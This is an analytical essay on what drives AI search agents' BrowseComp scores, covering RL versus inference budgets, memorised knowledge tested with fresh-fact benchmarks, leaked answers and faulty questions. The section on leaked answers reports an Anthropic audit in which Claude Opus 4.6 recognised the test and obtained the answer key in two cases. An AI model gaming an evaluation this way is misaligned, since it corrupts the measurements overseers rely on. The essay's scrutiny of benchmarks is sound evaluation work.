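For the launch scores, S(untrained, large) would be GPT-4o's score with a browser and as much time as deep research had. OpenAI didn't publish that score. Under the second method, training would account for all 49.6 points if the score were still 1.9%, but only 21.5 points if it were 30%.

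This is the main reply to Ord's argument, and he accepts much of it. He writes that RL teaches a model to use long chains of thought productively. His figures therefore help predict what a better score will cost, but they don't show that a developer could have got the same score by giving the old model more time.

Other critics dispute how much the costs matter. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds Ord's framing useful, but argues that the cost of reaching a given ability level falls fast and that the data on scaling up RL are thin. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an AI system may use more computation simply because it has taken on a bigger task, which would also cost more to give to a person. Redwood suspects that only a minority of 2025's progress came from making larger budgets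 useful, and gives the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely example.

BrowseComp results partly support the critics. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher. Longer searches can't explain that difference, but it reflects every change between the two models, not just RL.

OpenRouter's results also suggest that later models need less computation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 57.0% with five search turns, and it cost about four cents and took 89 seconds of generation time per question. Deep research scored 51.5%, and its queries in ChatGPT took 5 to 30 minutes. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference in time, and a 2026 model may already know more of the answers. But these results don't fit the idea that scores rise only because models search for longer.

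### Large budgets without search training

The two ways of dividing the gain would give the same result if untrained models used long searches well. GPT-4o's 1.3-point gain from browsing doesn't show whether they do, because GPT-4o may have stopped searching early.

Repeated attempts alone would probably not have raised GPT-4o's score much. If it had a 1.9% chance on every question, 64 attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 71% of the time. But the correct answer would appear only about once among the 64, so a vote would rarely select it, and the developer would need a reliable way to check answers. GPT-4o's chances also surely varied between questions, which would lower the 71%.

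Some models don't benefit from a larger budget. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B usually searched once and then answered, so a higher limit would have made no difference. Anthropic found that raising the token limit improved the scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but not those of Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. Sonnet 4.5 could search to some extent, since it scored 24.1% in DeepSeek's comparison, but it seems to have lacked something a model needs to benefit from a very long search. Anthropic doesn't identify what that is.

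*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found a related pattern on 107 other agent tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Newer models solved tasks on which their success was hard to predict from older models' results.

Other experiments, however, improved agents' scores without further training. The agent that Allabadi and colleagues rebuilt answered six of 60 questions with a longer search loop, up from none. gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 9.0% to 33.3% when Tang and colleagues allowed it more turns. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss as a reasoning model, and has not published enough to show how much training it had with search tools. Its result shows that a model may not need training for a particular harness, but not that it needs no training at all.

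WebSailor-V2 comes closest to a full test of RL and context length, reporting scores for three of the four combinations. The agent scored 35.3% with RL and a long context, 24.4% with a long context but no RL, and about 16% with RL but only 32,000 tokens of context. The paper doesn't report a score without RL at 32,000 tokens. If that score was also about 16%, RL added nothing to short searches and about 11 points to long ones.

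## Tests of memory and leaked answers

An agent can get a BrowseComp question right without working out the answer through web research. It may have learned enough about the subject in pretraining to remember the answer or guess it. It may also have seen a leaked copy of the question and answer, either in its training text or while searching. Broad knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so if it explains much of a score, base models account for more of that score. Leaked answers inflate a score without reflecting any ability.

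The most detailed study of the problem is *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026. It comes from researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. They argue that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, which the researchers call intrinsic knowledge dependence.

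### Answering without tools

The researchers first tested six models without any search tools, giving them four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. On another benchmark, BrowseComp-ZH, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%. The average over all six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

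With search, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4, which left them about three points apart. The researchers conclude that a total score combines a model's stored knowledge with its search ability. That is probably right, but the closed-book scores are not fully comparable because DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with its reasoning switched off, while the Kimi and GLM models could reason at length first.

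These scores are pass@4, so they can't be set directly against the single-attempt launch scores, but they do limit what pass@1 can be. For a given pass@4, pass@1 is lowest when the model has the same chance on every question, which gives

1 − (1 − pass@4)^(1/4) ≤ pass@1 ≤ pass@4.

MiniMax's pass@1 without tools is therefore between 13.7% and 44.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is between 5.5% and 20.4%. When BrowseComp launched, o1 scored 9.9% without a browser. MiniMax evidently answers more questions from memory than o1 did, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro may not. The comparison favours the newer models, because OpenAI's trainers had removed questions that o1 could answer.

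The closed-book prompt also encouraged guessing, with instructions to commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues and to make a best guess when uncertain. The model could make up to four different guesses in four attempts, so a correct answer may have been guessed rather than recalled.

### Removing the evidence

For the next test, the researchers took the fixed collection of documents from BrowseComp-Plus, deleted every document that supported a correct answer and let the agents search what was left. All six models did worse than they had with no tools at all:

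| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 | Search with evidence removed, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers think this suggests that the agents use search to confirm their own guesses. They think a robust agent would discount useless results and keep a plausible answer.

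But an agent that truly depended on memory would have kept its remembered answers and scored about 26%. These agents mostly gave them up when they found no support, which is also how a careful researcher might behave. Suppose that an agent half-remembers *The Tin Orchard* and gives it a 40% chance of being the answer. If the novel is right, the agent expects to find a supporting page 80% of the time. If it is wrong, the agent expects to find a page that seems to support it 10% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the novel is right falls to

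0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 13%.

The agents had no reason to suspect that someone had removed the evidence, so dropping the answer was often reasonable.

Two details of the set-up also lowered the scores. The collection still contained its misleading documents, so nearly everything that seemed useful pointed to a wrong answer. The closed-book prompt called for a best guess, but the default prompt for search agents included an instruction to avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that followed this instruction and declined to answer got no credit.

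Tools can also lower scores when no evidence has been removed. *AgentHop* (2026), a multiple-choice test about scientific papers and their citations, compared 19 models with and without tools, and three did worse with them. Some of the losses in the evidence-removal test may therefore come from the difficulty of working with tools.

The test shows that search can make an agent abandon a correct answer, but it is much weaker evidence about where the agents' ordinary BrowseComp scores come from. A fairer version would use the same prompt in both conditions, require a final guess, and include a run with only irrelevant documents in the collection. If scores stayed near 26% in that run, the misleading documents would have caused most of the loss.

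### Where the queries come from

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, it came from the model's own reasoning in more than half of the queries and from retrieved material in the rest. The share from reasoning rose above 60% in later rounds.

This fits the idea of guessing and confirming, but a query that comes from an agent's own reasoning doesn't always mean the agent remembers the answer. If a search for "ship's radio operator" fails, a good agent might try "wireless officer", a phrase that no page has given it, or look for lists of flooded towns. Both queries come from the model, but they are part of a real search. A rising share late in a search could mean that the agent has run out of leads and is trying new ideas.

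After retrieving a document that supported the answer, the agents also used it in their reasoning or final answer within three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. They may have had good reasons to ignore some of these documents, such as an earlier page establishing the same fact, and they may have used others later. Still, the low rate suggests that agents miss a good deal of useful evidence.

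Even when an agent starts from a remembered guess, checking it can take work, because wrong candidates often fit many of the clues. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models check candidate answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions one clue at a time. In a small sample of wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the model judged that the evidence supported 81% of the individual checks.

### Questions about the last 90 days

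To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote a new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built it.

The researchers collected recent events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They kept only obscure events, because a model might have learned about famous ones through late updates to its training. The news source alone shrank from 459,000 articles to about 1,000. They also dropped facts that might still change, such as a film's total revenue.

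Human annotators turned these events into questions with several clues. A question in this style might ask which small press last month reissued a 1960s novel set in a drowned town by a former ship's radio operator. Other people then tested each question:

- Verifiers followed the chain of evidence and checked that the answer met every condition. They also reviewed alternative answers from four models, each of which had tried the question eight times.
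- Three people tried to solve the question by web search. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped it.
- Verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they found enough to answer the question, the researchers dropped it as well.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. The scores below are averages over four attempts, so they are comparable to pass@1:

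| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
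| GLM-5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The study's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but it is smaller for the two DeepSeek models. The average drop is about 29 points. With 335 questions, the sampling error on a LiveBrowseComp score is roughly 2.7 points, so the order of the top four models is weak evidence of which is best.

These results are good evidence that the agents can search. Memory alone accounts for less than two points on LiveBrowseComp, so even the lowest-scoring agent gets at least 26 points from using the tools.

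### How much of the drop comes from memory

Lower scores on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp could also mean that the new questions are harder. To check this, the researchers had a separate group of people try questions from both sets, using only web search and working for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took about as long on both. The Decoder concludes that the models scored lower because they could no longer use memory as a shortcut.

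That is the most likely explanation for much of the drop, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. Many of the new questions start from structured databases. A person can filter a film database by date, but an agent that only searches and reads pages may not be able to. The comparison may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference. If people had tried 100 questions from each set, for example, the sampling error on the difference would be about 6.5 points.

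The closed-book scores offer a rough way to check how much memory could explain. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share m of BrowseComp's questions, and that it solves the others as often as it solves LiveBrowseComp's, with probability s. Its BrowseComp score is then

m + (1 − m)s.

For MiniMax M2.5, with s at 28.0%, a score of 60.4% requires m to be 45%, which is almost exactly its closed-book pass@4. Memory could therefore explain its whole drop if it can reliably reproduce those answers. The other five models with closed-book scores would need to have memorized 37% to 52% of the answers, but they answered only 20% to 26% of the questions correctly within four attempts.

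The remainder could come from partial knowledge. A model may not know the novel from the clues alone, but may know a few footballers who became composers, which gives it a much better place to start. The new questions could also be harder for agents in some way that doesn't affect people.

Partial knowledge also helps on LiveBrowseComp. In the question about the small press, a model that remembers *The Tin Orchard* only has to look up who reissued it, while a model that doesn't must find the novel first. The closed-book scores show that memory isn't enough to answer these questions, but it can still make the search easier. Contrary to the study's claim, the differences between models on LiveBrowseComp therefore don't come from search skill alone.

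### A second test on recent facts

The nearest thing to an independent replication came a month later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, used a team of AI agents to write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. In a two-hour limit per question, people solved 22% of them. Some results on the English questions were:

| Model | With tools | Without tools |
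|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5 | 39.2% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.5% | 0.8% |

As on LiveBrowseComp, scores are generally low without tools, and with tools they are well below those on BrowseComp but far above zero. The 9.0% for Opus 4.8 also shows that tests of recent facts start to measure memory again as new models appear. The model came out in late May 2026, so it may have learned some facts from early in the year.

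The low scores with tools have other causes too. Wang and colleagues allowed only 40 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of V4-Pro, exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its highest reasoning effort and scored 16.5%. At a lower effort it exceeded the limit about half as often and scored 34.5%. The questions are also less reliable than ones people write. Human reviewers checked 400 of the 800 questions and found that 12.2% failed at least one test of the evidence, the wording or the answer.

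Without tools, four models from the Qwen3.5 family scored 0.8% to 2.9% on the English questions, with no clear effect of base-model size. With tools, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% and the 397-billion-parameter model scored 42.0%, roughly double the odds of a correct answer. The larger WebSailor and MiroThinker models had a similar advantage on BrowseComp. If size helps this much even when memory can't supply the answer, large models must have some other advantage, such as better planning or more background knowledge.

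The two tests give different results for DeepSeek-V3.2. The LiveBrowseComp paper emphasises that model rankings changed on its test, and this model moved the most. It ranked last of the eleven models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp, where its score was only 13.8 points lower. On EvoBrowseComp, however, it scored 28.4 points lower than on BrowseComp, a slightly larger drop than that of GLM-5 or Qwen3.5-397B.

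LiveBrowseComp lists the model's scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH as 51.4% and 65.0%, exactly the published scores that Wang and colleagues repeat. The researchers may have copied them from a test that used a different harness, which would make the drop meaningless.

The change in rankings depends almost entirely on DeepSeek-V3.2. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The study reports 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. The scores in the table above give a correlation for the second pair of about 0.77 with all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek-V3.2. BrowseComp predicts the order of the other ten models on LiveBrowseComp very well, though it overstates how often they succeed.

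### What the tests of memory mean for the 2025 jump

BrowseComp scores rose from about 50% to above 90% between 2025 and 2026, and stored knowledge may account for part of the rise. Measuring that part would require testing older models on fresh questions too. LiveBrowseComp would be a fair test of GPT-4o, o1 and later models, if developers can still run them, because their stored knowledge doesn't cover events after their training ended. The trend in those scores would be a much better measure of how search ability has changed.

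Without such scores, the fresh questions can't measure the size of the jump at launch. They do make the jump harder to dismiss as a product of memory, since similar agents can clearly find facts they have never seen. But both studies tested finished models, so neither can show whether that ability came from reinforcement learning, imitation or better pretraining.

### Leaked answers

A high closed-book score can come from broad knowledge or from copies of the benchmark in the training data. o1's 9.9% must be mostly broad knowledge, because OpenAI measured it before BrowseComp was public. For models from 2026, nobody can tell which it is from the score alone. Researchers could find out by writing new questions in the same style about old facts and keeping them private. A model with broad knowledge should do about as well on these as on BrowseComp, while one that had memorised the benchmark's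 answers would do much worse.

Leaks that an agent finds during a search are easier to detect because they appear in the record of the attempt. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and found that a team of agents had solved 11 of 1,266 questions in an unintended way. Nine of these cases involved ordinary public leaks in papers and blog posts, according to a summary of Anthropic's post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. In the other two, the model recognised the test and obtained the test's answers.

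Anthropic then blocked the leaked answers and ran the 11 questions again. The agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The audit can't detect answers that the model memorised in training, and it may have missed some leaks during search, as Anthropic's first check did. But only a great many undetected cases would change the overall picture. Even if there were ten times as many cases as the audit found, and the model would have failed all of those questions without the leaks, the score would fall by less than nine points.

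Other benchmarks have worse leaks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on some sets. Websites for students copy exam questions widely, so these rates probably don't apply to BrowseComp. On one set, their automatic method found 83.3% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified. If Anthropic's audit missed leaks at the same rate, the true number would be about 13 instead of 11.

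Deep research's launch score of 51.5% is the least likely to have benefited from such leaks. OpenAI published the benchmark and the score together, so nobody outside the company could have posted the answers beforehand. Later scores become harder to trust as the questions and answers spread.

### Faulty questions

Errors in the benchmark tend to lower scores. Zhao and colleagues looked for errors in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions by splitting each question into separate requirements and having a model check each requirement against the documents. They reviewed a question by hand if its reference answer failed a requirement or if several answers met all of them.

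They confirmed 10 faulty questions, or 5% of the sample. With so few cases, the true rate in BrowseComp-Plus could plausibly be between 3% and 9%, and the method may have missed some faulty questions. The rate in the full BrowseComp is probably higher, because BrowseComp-Plus excludes questions for which its makers couldn't find evidence for every clue.

An agent can still be marked correct on a faulty question, either because the question leads to the intended answer despite a wrong detail or because two answers are valid and the agent happens to choose the one in the key. But if 5% of BrowseComp's questions were faulty, that would be about 63 questions, more than half the number that GPT-6 Astra missed. A score close to 100% would then be suspicious, because an agent that searched honestly should sometimes disagree with a faulty answer key.
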